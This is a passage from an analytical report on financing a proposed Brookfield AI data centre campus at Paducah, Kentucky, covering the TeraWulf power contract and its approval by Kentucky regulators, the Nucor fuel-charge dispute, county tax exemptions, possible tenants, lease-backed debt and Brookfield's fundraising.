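In the cover letter to its filing, *Justified DataPower LLC/TeraWulf Inc. Retail Electric Service Agreement* (2026), Big Rivers told the Commission that TeraWulf had a "take or pay" minimum of 482 megawatts for six years. The minimum applies to the cooperatives' fixed charges and the transmission charge, which TeraWulf must pay as if it were using all 482 megawatts. It pays for energy only as it uses it. Each October, TeraWulf estimates how much power it will need in the planning year that starts the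 following June, and Big Rivers buys capacity to match. An idle data centre would therefore owe nothing for energy and, after the current year, perhaps little for capacity.

The minimum may last longer than Big Rivers told the Commission. The contract lets TeraWulf ask for a reduction only "after" the sixth year, with at least 18 months' notice. On a literal reading, the earliest cut would come seven and a half years after completion.

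A contract like this would not finance a gas plant. Big Rivers can buy less from MISO when TeraWulf needs less, but NextEra will have to pay its lenders whether or not the campus runs. At Paducah, the minimum payment would have to cover the cost of the plants as well as the wires, and continue for much longer than six years. The Ratepayer Protection Pledge also implies this.

The collateral would also need to grow. Collateral equal to two average months of TeraWulf's estimated bill would be about $40 million. The same formula would give roughly $150 million at Paducah, enough to protect the cooperatives against a few weeks of unpaid market purchases but far too little to repay NextEra for finished plants.

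TeraWulf has no right to buy out the contract early. TeraWulf or either cooperative can leave at the end of the 15-year term with two years' notice, and any of them can cancel if TeraWulf has not completed construction within three years of the contract taking effect. If TeraWulf fails to pay, the cooperatives can cut off the power or end the contract on ten days' notice. They can then claim their direct losses, but not lost profits.

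The customer named in the contract is Justified DataPower LLC, a TeraWulf subsidiary, and the contract contains no guarantee from TeraWulf. If the project failed and the collateral ran out, the cooperatives might have a claim only against the failed project. They accept this because they would lose little more than future income. NextEra's lenders would be in a much worse position under the same terms.

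One clause lets TeraWulf pledge the power contract as security for a loan without asking the cooperatives, which have agreed to sign the usual documents with its lenders. This would suit Brookfield's lenders, because a lender that took over the data centre could also take over its electricity supply.

The emergency clause is less attractive because it lets Big Rivers cut off TeraWulf before all customers except those who have accepted interruptible service. Big Rivers can do this if MISO declares its highest level of energy emergency, when MISO may have to order blackouts. Full batteries at Paducah could cover only the first few hours of an interruption, so a tenant would want to know who would pay for a longer one.

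### The objections and the Commission's reasons

The dispute over TeraWulf was sharper in public than in the formal case. The Kentucky Public Service Commission noted in its 17 June order, *Electronic Tariff Filing of Big Rivers Electric Corporation* (2026), that the state Attorney General was the only participant not party to the contract. TeraWulf said that the Attorney General's office supported its request for a faster decision. The case docket, the Commission's *View Case Filings for* (2026), shows that Big Rivers filed a joint motion in late July asking for a decision on the written record.

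Residents spoke at a public meeting in Hancock County, but the Commission took no evidence there. Many worried about pollution and their bills. Gary Elder, who worked at the smelter for 40 years, thought the tax revenue might make the project worthwhile. But he told Niemeyer (2026), in *State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County*, "We haven't seen the bad yet." Tate (2026), in *With more data centers on the horizon, communities worry*, reported that similar worries about electricity costs were common at public meetings across Kentucky, Tennessee and West Virginia.

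An attorney with an environmental legal group was concerned that other customers might have to help pay for regional transmission built to serve the data centre. The contract partly addresses this by requiring TeraWulf to pay any charges for MISO transmission projects that arise from its own service. But MISO spreads the cost of some large lines over many utilities, and a contract between three parties in Kentucky can't control how much of that cost reaches customers elsewhere. The same problem could arise at Paducah if its demand led MISO to build new lines.

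The Commission found that the contract had "adequate protections" for existing customers and that its rates were "fair, just and reasonable", mainly because TeraWulf would pay the market price of its power and the cost of delivering it, so the cooperatives would not subsidise the company. The Commission also cited the safeguards in case the data centre used much less power than planned, Niemeyer reported. TeraWulf's press release, carried in tEDmag's *Kentucky PSC Approves Power Agreement for TeraWulf AI Campus* (2026), added that the Commission had found that the contract did not give the company an unreasonable preference over other customers.

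The economic benefits were a supporting reason. TeraWulf promised at least 90 jobs, compared with the roughly 600 people the smelter had employed. The Commission said the cooperatives could receive tens of millions of dollars, but it called the local tax revenue "not guaranteed". Some of the cooperatives' money could reach other customers, because once Big Rivers' earnings exceed a set multiple of its interest costs, it uses 60% of the excess to pay down past costs that customers would otherwise owe and returns 40% as bill credits.

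The approval came with two conditions that Brookfield could also face. The cooperatives need the Commission's consent to change the contract, and TeraWulf must file its noise and air pollution studies when it completes them.

These reasons would apply to Paducah while the campus bought its power from MISO, but they would be harder to apply to NextEra's plants. The Commission would have to consider whether customers would be protected if the plants ran over budget, opened late or lost their only large buyer. It might also ask who would pay for the surplus power, which the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) said would help reduce costs for families and businesses. A surplus can lower bills only if other customers can buy it for less than they pay now.

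### The steel mill discount

Big Rivers' customers have reason to be wary, because they have been paying part of another large company's power costs. Nucor, a steelmaker, opened a mill in Meade County in late 2022 under a contract the Commission had approved in 2020. The mill pays a fixed price for energy and is exempt from the charge Big Rivers uses to recover changes in its fuel costs, so Big Rivers collected Nucor's share from its other customers.

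Don Gulley, who runs Big Rivers, put the cost at about $11 million a year, according to Forward Kentucky's *Kentuckians paid millions in electricity costs for a steel mill*. That averages about $90 a year per customer, though households would usually pay less and factories more. The total from 2023 through 2031, when the discount ends, would be about $99 million.

Gulley and the heads of the three local cooperatives defended the arrangement. The mill employs more than 400 people, and its business had strengthened Big Rivers' finances after two aluminium smelters stopped buying its power. Gulley warned that if the Commission ordered refunds, Big Rivers might need an emergency rate increase and could struggle to meet its loan obligations. Byron Gary, an attorney with the Kentucky Resources Council, replied that one-off contracts with large users could shift costs like these onto other people's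 bills unnoticed.

Big Rivers' history with Nucor supports Gary. In its 2019 application, Big Rivers told the Commission it expected Nucor's rates to cover the extra cost of serving the mill and contribute to its fixed costs. The fuel charge doesn't seem to have come up. When staff discussed the charge in October 2022, most thought it would be improper to use it to recover Nucor's fuel costs from other members. The chief executive at the time did so anyway, and the board did not discuss the decision until after Gulley took over in 2024, according to a June 2026 report that the Commission ordered Big Rivers to file.

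In May 2026 the Commission ruled that Big Rivers must include Nucor's purchases when it calculates the fuel charge, so the cost can no longer be hidden there. But it let Big Rivers propose a separate charge to recover Nucor's reasonable costs from its other customers. By mid-August the Commission had not approved that charge, as it noted in *An Examination of the Application of the Fuel Adjustment Clause*. If the Commission approves it, households could keep paying for the discount until the end of 2031, but they would see the amount on their bills.

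TeraWulf's contract avoids this problem because Big Rivers will keep a separate MISO account for the data centre, charge it directly for what it uses and leave it out of the fuel charge. The problem would return if Big Rivers mixed the costs or output of NextEra's plants with those of its existing plants. A Paducah contract could prevent this by giving NextEra's plants their own accounts and requiring Big Rivers to publish any cost it moved to other customers.

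If Big Rivers failed to recover 2% of a $900 million yearly power bill for the campus, the loss would be $18 million, well above what Nucor's discount now costs Big Rivers' customers.

Big Rivers also settled federal allegations that in 2023 it misreported the condition of one of its generating units in the MISO market. It has since replaced the executives involved, added checks and handed many routine market tasks to an outside firm. Brookfield would still be asking a small organisation to buy much more power than it ever has for a single customer.

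### What McCracken County could collect

McCracken County's 2026 tax rate for equipment is $0.1783 per $100 of value. At that rate, $50 billion of equipment would yield about $89 million a year before exemptions. The $50 billion is a round number slightly above the earlier range of $32 billion to $48 billion for one set of computers. At $32 billion, the county would collect $57 million. Schools and other local bodies set their own rates, so the full local tax bill would be higher.

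The county could not count on the same amount each year, because the tax depends on the equipment's current value and computers lose value quickly. If $50 billion of equipment lost a fifth of its original value each year, the tax would fall from $89 million in the first year to $18 million in the fifth. The five-year total would be $267 million, compared with $446 million if the tax stayed at its first-year level. Replacing the computers would raise the tax again, but before then a county that had borrowed against the first year's revenue could have trouble making its repayments.

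Greater Paducah Economic Development's *Paducah American Energy Hub Announcement* (2026) compared the $100 billion investment with the total assessed value of local property. The comparison gives a sense of scale but overstates the likely tax base if the $100 billion includes replacement computers, which would not all be on the site at once.

The buildings may also be worth less than Brookfield's forecasts imply. TeraWulf expects its site and first data halls to cost $10 million to $12 million per megawatt of computing capacity. At that rate, buildings for Paducah's 1.2 gigawatts of computing would cost $12 billion to $14 billion, less than half of the $32 billion estimated earlier from Brookfield's white paper. The lower cost would make the $100 billion even harder to explain without counting computers, and most of the property tax would probably come from machines that the owner can move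 or replace.

Taxes on electricity could be steadier, because the revenue would depend on how much the campus ran rather than on the age of its computers. TeraWulf expects to contribute about $7 million a year to local schools. The amount varies with MISO prices, so it appears to be a tax on the company's power bill. At the same tax rate and power price, the full Paducah campus would pay about $26 million a year.

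### How exemptions could reduce the tax

Three kinds of tax relief could apply, with very different effects on the county:

- Industrial revenue bonds. A local government issues the bonds, takes legal ownership of the property and leases it to the company. The property then becomes largely exempt from local property tax because a public body owns it. The company repays the bonds, so taxpayers don't normally owe the debt. Local officials can ask for payments in place of the lost tax, and the amount is open to negotiation.
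- The data centre incentive. Kentucky can exempt a qualifying data centre's equipment from its 6% sales tax. The state would give up most of the money, and the county's property tax would not change.
- The manufacturing exemption. Kentucky does not let local governments tax machinery used in manufacturing, and whether a data centre qualifies is disputed. Its owner could argue that the machines turn electricity and data into a product for sale. The county could answer that computing is a service. Brookfield calls its data centres "AI factories", but a marketing term would not settle the question.

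| Treatment of $50 billion of new equipment | County property tax in the first year | State sales tax on the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| No relief | $89 million | $3 billion |
| Data centre incentive only | $89 million | None |
| Data centre incentive and revenue bonds, with payments at half the normal tax | $45 million | None |
| Data centre incentive and manufacturing exemption | None | None |

The sales tax matters most to investors. An exemption would save them $3 billion, as much as the county would collect in property tax over about 34 years at $89 million a year. That property tax is only about 1% of the $8 billion a year estimated earlier for a tenant renting both buildings and computers, so local officials could reasonably doubt that a project of this size depended on avoiding it.

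Revenue bonds could also complicate the borrowing. Lenders normally want security over equipment that the borrower owns, but here the county would own the equipment and lease it to Brookfield. Lawyers have standard ways of handling this, though at Paducah the lenders would already be relying on a federal lease for the land.

Federal ownership would remove the land from the county's tax rolls, but the land is a small part of the project's value. Kentucky generally taxes a private company's interest in public land that it leases for profit, as well as the buildings and machines the company owns there, so the exemption for federal property would not automatically cover Brookfield's data centre. A tenant that brought its own computers would owe the tax on them and could seek its own exemption. Federal ownership would not be an issue for any power equipment on private land nearby.

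### The governor's order

On 6 August 2026, eight days after the Paducah announcement, Governor Andy Beshear issued an executive order under which data centre developers are to pay their share of taxes, follow environmental laws and "build a meaningful relationship" with the community (Niemeyer, 2026).

TeraWulf agreed to the requirements eight days later. It filed an energy plan with the Commission, partly because Commission staff had asked for one at a meeting on 11 August, according to TeraWulf's *Energy Plan* (2026). The Commission approved TeraWulf's power contract the following week. Paul Prager, TeraWulf's chief executive, said the company was paying the costs of its own power use and protecting existing customers, and called this "the right model for responsible data center development".

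TeraWulf's promise to pay its "share" of taxes is hard to test because it doesn't specify an amount. The company could obtain every exemption in the table and still say it had paid all the tax it owed. A written agreement on yearly payments would be worth more to McCracken County, especially if it guaranteed a minimum payment as the computers aged.

The county will have the most influence over that agreement before Brookfield starts to build. It can refuse to issue revenue bonds, but it doesn't own the land or decide whether the power contract goes ahead. The state has more influence. If the Commission's staff treat Paducah as they treated TeraWulf, Brookfield will have to explain how it plans to meet the governor's requirements while it is still waiting for approval to buy power.

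## Who would rent the computing capacity

Brookfield does not appear to have signed a tenant for the Paducah campus by early December 2026, and news coverage has not identified a likely one. Paducah American Energy Hub has told residents only to expect work from "America's most advanced artificial intelligence companies". That could mean several tenants, or one cloud company that rents the whole campus and uses it to serve AI laboratories.

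Landlords often announce a lease without naming the tenant. Giga Energy, a Texas developer, signed a ten-year, $1 billion lease for a 60-megawatt data centre with an unnamed AI cloud company, according to *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease* (Bacudo, 2026). Glitchwire, a small technology news site, reported that another developer, Hut 8, had signed a 15-year, $9.8 billion lease with an unnamed company. Brookfield has announced no such lease for Paducah.

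SB Energy and its partners announced their project at Portsmouth, the other former enrichment plant, in March 2026. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, the same size as the Portsmouth project, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). If it is the same campus, the developers took about five months to announce a tenant, so Paducah's partners, who have had a little over four, are not late by comparison.

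### Three ways to rent out the campus

| | Building only | Building and chips | Computing sold to many customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | The tenant | Brookfield's investors or a finance company | Radiant, or a company that leases chips to it |
| Likely contract length | 10 to 20 years | About five years | From on-demand use to about five years |
| Who loses if demand falls during the contract | The tenant | The tenant, as long as it can pay | Radiant's owners, on any capacity without a contract |
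| Who loses if demand is weak afterwards | The building's owners | The owners of the building and the chips | Radiant's owners and the building's owners |

The Hut 8 lease is an example of the first arrangement. Its rent averages $653 million a year, almost the same as the $655 million Hut 8 expects to earn after running costs, so the tenant evidently pays nearly all of those costs. The tenant can renew for three more five-year periods, which would raise the total to about $25.1 billion. But it will presumably renew only if it can't find something cheaper, so the landlord still bears the risk that rents will be low in 15 years.

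The second arrangement brings in more rent for a shorter time. Boost Run, a cloud company, will supply the AI developer Cohere with dedicated chips for five years for $525.6 million, or about $105 million a year, according to Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal*. A five-year contract may pay for most of the chips, but when it ends the building will still have most of its useful life left and probably most of its debt unpaid.

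In the third arrangement, losing one customer matters less, and the owner can raise prices quickly when chips are scarce. But customers on short contracts can leave just as quickly, and the owner would then have idle chips and an empty building.

### Radiant, Brookfield's own cloud business

Brookfield's company Radiant could use the second or third arrangement. The Information reported that Radiant would make Brookfield the first major investment firm to try to lease chips directly to AI developers. In February 2026 Radiant merged with Ori Industries, a London cloud company, and became the fund's second seed investment, according to Tech.eu's *Radiant and Ori merge to deliver sovereign AI cloud at utility scale* (2026). Sources valued the merged company at $1.3 billion, according to Reuters' *Brookfield's new AI unit Radiant valued at $1.3 billion after merger* (2026).

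Radiant tries to limit its risk by signing customers for a chip's expected life, which it puts at five years, according to Private Equity Wire's *Brookfield acquires Ori to launch AI chip leasing venture*. Rashid told reporters, "We are not speculatively buying chips and hoping that they will come," BeBeez reported. But Ori also sold computing on demand, according to its adviser PwC (2026). If Radiant keeps that business, some of its chips will have no long-term contract.

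Radiant may not own all of the chips either. Data Sales Co., an equipment leasing firm, provided Ori with about $100 million of lease financing for servers and network equipment over two years. If Radiant leased chips this way at Paducah, the leasing firm would own them, but Radiant would owe the payments whether or not it had customers.

Radiant will have priority to lease any data centre developed under the fund, according to Reuters' *Brookfield to start cloud business amid AI frenzy, The Information reports* (2025). Digital Today called this a right of first refusal and added that Brookfield would also lease space to outside cloud companies. It is unclear whether the right covers Paducah, because Brookfield has not said that the fund will pay for the campus. If the right does cover the campus, an outside tenant would want a waiver from Radiant before spending months on negotiations.

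Radiant is an unlikely tenant for the whole campus:

- It sells mainly to governments, large companies and telecoms operators that want to keep their data in their own country. It is starting in Europe and then plans to expand to Qatar. The partners at Paducah expect American AI companies.
- The lowest estimate for one set of computers at Paducah is $32 billion, about 25 times Radiant's reported value.
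- Saudi Aramco's venture capital arm, an investor in Ori, was expected to keep a stake in Radiant, so the Energy Department might have to decide whether its rules on foreign influence applied.

Lenders would also gain little from a lease to Radiant alone. The fund has a stake in Radiant, so if it also owned the campus, its investors would be on both sides of the lease. Lenders would have to look at Radiant's customers to find out where the rent came from.

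Radiant could still manage the campus or find customers for it, as it will at Drax, a power station in northern England. Brookfield announced a data centre there in November 2026, also without a tenant. Radiant is responsible for design and for finding customers there, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Drax Turns a 4 GW Grid Connection Into a £20 Billion AI* (2026), and is supposed to sign the main ones before construction starts. The first phase also needs planning approval and a final investment decision from each partner, according to Stan's *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain’s largest power station* (2026).

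Paducah's $100 billion budget looks high compared with Drax's. Brookfield expects to spend £2.5 billion, or about $3.4 billion, on the first 100 megawatts at Drax, apparently including chips. At that rate, Paducah's 1.2 gigawatts of compute capacity would cost about $40 billion. Drax already has a large grid connection, but NextEra's plants would account for only $8 billion to $12 billion of the roughly $60 billion difference. This adds to the evidence that Paducah's budget includes replacing computers over 20 years.

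### How much debt a lease can support

Lenders want a tenant's rent to exceed the loan payments by a margin, which they call cover. If they require cover of 1.3, the borrower needs $1.30 of income for every $1 of loan payments due that year. Dividing the yearly income by the cover gives the most the borrower can repay each year. The largest loan it can take is what those repayments are worth today after allowing for interest (their present value).

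Take the earlier $1 billion building, which earns $90 million a year after running costs. With cover of 1.3, it can afford $90 million ÷ 1.3, or about $69 million a year. At 6% interest, with equal yearly payments over *n* years:

Loan = $69.2 million × (1 − 1.06⁻ⁿ) ÷ 0.06

The loan comes to $794 million with a 20-year lease but $510 million with a 10-year lease at the same rent, because the shorter lease gives lenders half as many payments to collect.

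| Length of lease | Most that lenders would provide | Equity the owners must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | $794 million | $206 million |
| 15 years | $672 million | $328 million |
| 10 years | $510 million | $490 million |
| 5 years | $292 million | $708 million |

The table excludes rent after the lease ends. For a building in a city where many companies want space, lenders might count some of that rent and let the borrower repay part of the loan only at the end of its term. They would probably be more cautious in Paducah, where the campus might have no other large customer nearby and the ground lease could end after ten years.

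The Texas leases give a rough idea of what Paducah could borrow. Hut 8's tenant will pay an average of about $1.9 million a year for each megawatt, and Giga's about $1.7 million. For 1.2 gigawatts, that comes to about $2.2 billion and $2 billion a year. Assuming that the tenant paid the running costs, including electricity, the same cover and interest rate would support:

- about $17 billion of debt on a 15-year lease at Hut 8's average rent; or
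- about $11 billion on a ten-year lease at Giga's rent.

Whether that is enough depends on the cost of the buildings. At TeraWulf's construction costs, the total would be $12 billion to $14 billion, and the 15-year lease could in theory support borrowing more than that, though lenders would still insist on some equity. If the buildings cost the $32 billion implied by Brookfield's white paper, the lease would support borrowing about half of it.

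The first figure may be too generous, because Hut 8's rent rises by 3% a year. To average $653 million, it has to start at about $527 million. If lenders set equal repayments that the first year's rent could cover, the Paducah loan would fall from $17 billion to about $13 billion. They could avoid this by letting repayments rise with the rent.

### How Meta's guarantee supports Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how a rich tenant can get long-term finance without signing a long lease. On 21 October 2025 Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to develop and own the campus. The Blue Owl funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, and each has committed to pay the same share of the development costs, which total about $27 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025).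 The funds' share is about $21.6 billion and Meta's is about $5.4 billion.

The $27 billion pays for buildings and long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment, so it apparently excludes the computers. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings and received a one-time payment of $3 billion from the venture, according to Converge Digest. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash. The bond manager PIMCO and other investors lent part of the money the funds raised, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta* (2025).

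Verdict reported that Meta's leases initially run for only four years, with options to extend. In the example of the $1 billion building, a four-year lease would support a loan of just $240 million. But Meta also gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. Under such a guarantee, a tenant that leaves must pay the owner, usually up to a limit, if the property is worth less than an agreed amount.

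If lenders considered the guarantee as good as 16 years of rent, they could lend $700 million on the same building, almost three times as much. They would probably lend somewhat less, because the guarantee protects the value of the campus rather than each year's rent. Meta can leave early but would then have to bear some of the loss.

A similar deal could suit Paducah if Brookfield found a tenant as financially strong as Meta. Brookfield's clients could own most of the buildings, and the tenant would buy the chips. But Meta had chosen its site and started building before it brought in Blue Owl, whereas Brookfield has a site and still needs a tenant. That tenant might not want to guarantee the value of a campus whose location it had not chosen.

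### Microsoft, Google and other possible tenants

Microsoft and Google are plausible tenants, but this is an inference from their energy deals with Brookfield. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to support the development of more than 10.5 gigawatts of Brookfield's renewable power, and Google agreed in 2025 to buy up to 3 gigawatts of Brookfield's hydropower. Lenders would also readily accept either company as a tenant.

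These contracts are for electricity, though, and NextEra would supply the power at Paducah. Better evidence is that Brookfield's existing data centre companies already lease AI infrastructure to large technology companies, according to iTiger's *Brookfield Bets Big on Unlimited AI Computing Demand with Full-Service Infrastructure Offering*. The article doesn't connect any of those customers with Kentucky.

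Microsoft may be an easier fit than Google, because Brookfield plans to build most of its AI factories to an NVIDIA design and Google does much of its AI work on chips it designs itself. Brookfield could change the design for a tenant that signed early enough. Microsoft and Google also build their own data centres, so either would have to decide that renting at Paducah was cheaper or quicker.

An AI laboratory would fit the partners' description at least as well. OpenAI has leased an entire campus from SB Energy, and Anthropic has signed up to use TeraWulf's site in Kentucky for 20 years. Lenders might be less sure that a laboratory could pay for that long, and might ask a richer company to guarantee its rent. Without a guarantee, a 20-year lease to a laboratory might support less debt than a ten-year lease to Microsoft.

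### Whether to build before a tenant signs

Giga began construction in July 2026, four months before news of the lease, and expects to open in spring 2027. It may have had a tenant lined up privately by July. A developer might start early because a company that needs computing quickly may pay more for a building that is nearly ready. At the Texas rents, opening the whole Paducah campus a year sooner would also bring in about $2 billion.

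Rashid believes customers will be short of space and power for years. He told Walker that AI data centres in the United States would need more than 100 gigawatts by 2035 and that the grid could deliver only 30% of what was needed. If he is right, a vacant building with electricity would soon find a tenant.

But Paducah might not have enough electricity until NextEra upgrades the lines, and tenants couldn't use finished buildings without power. The scarcity Rashid describes is therefore a better reason to spend early on power lines and equipment than on buildings.

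Building before a tenant signs would also use a lot of equity, since even at TeraWulf's costs the buildings would take more than the fund's entire $10 billion target. Brookfield could afford to start with a 100-megawatt first phase, which would need only $1 billion to $1.2 billion. But it would still risk choosing the wrong cooling or electrical layout for the eventual tenant's chips, and a prospective tenant that knew the building was empty could demand a lower rent.

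Signing a tenant too soon is also risky. Rashid warned that newcomers to the industry might agree to construction dates they could not meet, and predicted "a few casualties". If Brookfield promised a tenant power in 2028 and the line upgrades were late, it might have to pay compensation or let the tenant cancel.

The most sensible course is probably to pay for design, permits and the first power work now, and wait for a lease before starting the buildings or ordering chips. That would fit Brookfield's stated policy of not building without contracted income, and its plan at Drax.

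At the pace of a traditional project, Brookfield would have to start building by about August 2027 to open even a first phase by the end of 2028. Giga says its own schedule of less than eight months is less than half that of a traditional project, which implies that such projects take at least 16 months.

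## How much of the money has been raised by December 2026

Brookfield's AI fund opened in November 2025 with $5 billion of equity commitments, half its target, and the total was still $5 billion at the end of June 2026. Brookfield raised much larger sums during 2026, but mostly for other funds. Even if the AI fund reaches its target, it could provide only a small part of the equity Paducah is likely to need.

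### The fund at its first close

A fund's first close is when the manager formally admits its first investors. In November 2025 Brookfield expected the AI fund's first close before the end of the year, according to PE Insights' *Brookfield smashes fundraising record, lifts credit reach with Oaktree acquisition*. It took place about six months later than expected. In its August 2026 results, Brookfield Asset Management said the close had brought "total commitments to date to $5 billion", the same figure it gave at the launch.

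The close most likely turned the launch investors' promises into signed agreements and added little new money. Both figures are rounded, so an increase of a few hundred million dollars might not show.

Half the target is a reasonable start for a new kind of fund, and managers usually go on raising money for a year or more after a first close. Rashid told analysts that demand for the fund "remains very strong" and that Brookfield was in advanced talks with a number of industrial partners, according to Brookfield Asset Management's *Q2 2026 Conference Call & Webcast Transcript* (2026). But to reach the target, new investors would together have to promise as much as all the existing ones.

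In September an investor document showed that NVIDIA's share was $2 billion, according to 金融界's *英伟达(NVDA.US)再加码AI基建* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The article says that NVIDIA has invested the money, but the headline of 金融界's *AI算力大事追踪* (2026), published later the same day, calls it a pledge. A pledge is more likely, since funds normally collect money from investors only as they need it.

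NVIDIA's $2 billion accounts for 40% of the $5 billion. Brookfield, the Kuwait Investment Authority and the other early investors supplied the remaining $3 billion. Because NVIDIA also gains from chip sales, its contribution is weaker evidence that the fund is a good investment than the same sum from a pension plan would be.

### What the third-quarter figures include

Brookfield Asset Management reported on 6 November that it had raised $25 billion across the firm in the third quarter and $123 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Much of the nine-month total came from within the Brookfield group. Its insurance business, Brookfield Wealth Solutions, supplied $45 billion in the second quarter alone, including a $40 billion mandate to manage money for the British insurer Just Group. Insurers mostly buy bonds and loans, so this money is more likely to go into loans to a data centre than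 into ownership of one.

Brookfield's clients committed about $50 billion to infrastructure over the past year, including $26 billion for the flagship infrastructure fund, according to secwatch.observer's *Brookfield Asset Management Q3 FRE $864M (+15%), DE $763M (+15%)* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. The summary gives a combined figure of $10 billion for AI infrastructure and infrastructure debt.

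That $10 billion equals the AI fund's target, but it doesn't show that the fund has reached it, because some of the money went to a strategy that lends to infrastructure projects. The summary doesn't include that amount.

Earlier figures give a rough estimate of how much of the $10 billion is for AI infrastructure. The mezzanine lending fund that had raised more than $4 billion by October 2025 appears to belong to the infrastructure debt strategy, which raised about $600 million more in the second quarter of 2026. If the $10 billion includes both amounts, at most $5.4 billion is for AI infrastructure, barely more than in June. If it excludes the earlier $4 billion, the AI fund could have up to $9.4 billion. The lower figure seems more likely, because the higher one would mean the fund had nearly doubled in one quarter, which Brookfield would have had good reason to publicise.

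| Pool of money | Amount | As of |
|---|---|---|
| The AI fund | $5 billion | June 2026 |
| AI infrastructure and infrastructure debt together | $10 billion | November 2026 |
| Flagship infrastructure fund | $26 billion | November 2026 |
| All money promised to Brookfield's funds but not yet called | $149 billion | June 2026 |

These amounts overlap, so they can't be added together. Brookfield can't move money freely between its funds, because each has its own investors and its own rules about what it may buy. The $149 billion includes money for real estate, private equity and lending, and much of it could never go to Paducah.

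The flagship fund is the most plausible source of extra equity, but Rashid told analysts that this fund treats data centres as one sector among many and often invests through established businesses with steady income. The AI fund is meant to build large new AI factories. On that description, Paducah fits the AI fund better during construction, and the flagship fund might be a more natural buyer once the campus is earning rent.

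Brookfield may also create new funds. Connor Teskey, the asset manager's chief executive, told analysts he expected "multiple vehicles dedicated to AI infrastructure over time". One of them could help to pay for the later phases at Paducah. Funds with other purposes are less likely to contribute. For example, *Brookfield's new CEO flexes the firm's soft power* (Balakrishnan, 2026) describes Brookfield's Maple Fund and a $50 billion bet on Canada, which would be an unlikely source of money for a campus in Kentucky.

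### What else the programme has to pay for

Paducah is one of several large projects that Brookfield has announced since it agreed its first deal with Bloom Energy in October 2025.

| Project | Maximum or reported sum | Date | Connection with the AI fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom Energy fuel cells | $25 billion, up from $5 billion | October 2025, enlarged 30 June 2026 | The original $5 billion was its first investment. Who will fund the increase is unclear. |
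| Radiant, the cloud business | Valued at $1.3 billion | Merged with Ori in February 2026 | Its second investment |
| Korean data centre, with NAVER and NVIDIA | $9 billion | 27 July 2026 | Unclear |
| Paducah | $100 billion, including NextEra's power plants | 29 July 2026 | Unclear |
| AI infrastructure in France | €30 billion, up from €20 billion | Increase reported in August 2026 | Unclear |
| Drax, first phase | £2.5 billion (about $3.4 billion) | November 2026 | Unclear |

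Most of these sums are upper limits. Insider Monkey's *Brookfield Quintupled Its AI Power Framework to $25 Billion*, which dates the Bloom increase to 30 June, calls the deal a framework. Under such an agreement, Brookfield would normally finance fuel cells project by project, as data centres order them, so it may never spend the full $25 billion. Rashid attributed the increase to strong customer demand and called it "a significant additional investment opportunity for our partners". This suggests Brookfield expects co-investors to provide much of the extra equity.

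The Korean project would expand an existing data centre, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Brookfield to commit up to $9 billion* (2026). Teskey said NVIDIA was a cornerstone investor and the technology partner in the computing business at the centre of the project. NVIDIA would therefore be investing in a buyer of its products, as it does with the AI fund.

If lenders provided three-quarters of the cost, the full Bloom agreement would need $6.25 billion of equity, the Korean project $2.25 billion and the first phase at Drax about $0.85 billion. Together they would need $9.35 billion, almost all of the AI fund's target. France would add at least $7.5 billion, even at one dollar to the euro. Brookfield would spend these sums over several years and share them with co-investors, but the fund would still have little to spare for Paducah if all the projects went ahead at full size.

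Some of Brookfield's other AI-related investments appear to be outside the fund. The energy section of Brookfield Asset Management's August results lists a $3 billion agreement to buy a North American energy storage company, and the infrastructure section lists $1 billion of extra funding for a US chip factory. The US government's $17.5 billion for Westinghouse's nuclear technology is also separate, because it is public financing for reactors.

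### NVIDIA's $500 billion financing plan

On 10 August 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced a plan to raise more than $500 billion for AI computing with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The companies had signed memorandums of understanding, which are usually statements of intent, and the release said the partnerships were still subject to final agreements. It didn't divide the money among the six firms or set a date for raising it. 金融界 later wrote that the group had promised to finance more than $500 billion of projects, a firmer commitment than any in the release.

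The plan concentrates on debt. Brush, King and Gillespie (2026), in *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment*, describe how a typical deal would work, drawing partly on an unnamed person familiar with it:

1. A company set up for the purpose borrows from investors, perhaps tens of billions of dollars at a time.
2. It uses NVIDIA computing equipment as security for the loan.
3. It leases the computing capacity to one of NVIDIA's customers, whose payments would presumably cover the debt.
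4. If that customer no longer needs the capacity, the company can lease it to another.

The last step protects lenders if one customer fails. It would help them much less if demand for computing fell everywhere, because the equipment would then be hard to lease to anyone.

NVIDIA said the money would come from third parties. But Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, wrote in a post that the company might provide financing support of "up to 25% of an opportunity". That could be as much as $8 billion for one set of computers at Paducah, based on the lowest earlier estimate of $32 billion. Huang didn't make clear whether NVIDIA would lend the money, invest it or guarantee someone else's loan.

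It is also unclear how much of the $500 billion would be new. Executives told reporters that many deals already under way could count towards it. Bloomberg had reported in July that NVIDIA was already in talks to finance $350 billion of chip purchases by OpenAI for SB Energy's campus in Ohio. If the partners counted that deal, it would make up 70% of the total.

The plan could finance computers at Paducah, but Brookfield would still have to find the equity and loans for the building. NVIDIA says the money is for its customers, including AI laboratories, large companies and cloud providers. A tenant that wanted NVIDIA chips could lease them from one of the new financing companies and rent the building from Brookfield, but the plan would not help a tenant that used its own chips, as Google often does.

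Leasing the computers this way would save Brookfield's investors from paying for them, but the building would then depend on another group of lenders. Felix Wang of Hedgeye Risk Management, an investment research firm, told Brush and colleagues that the plan made NVIDIA's products cheaper without really cutting their price, but also made future demand "more sensitive to credit conditions". If lenders stopped financing chips in 2028, Brookfield could have a finished building at Paducah and a tenant that couldn't afford the computers to fill it.

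### How much equity Paducah would need

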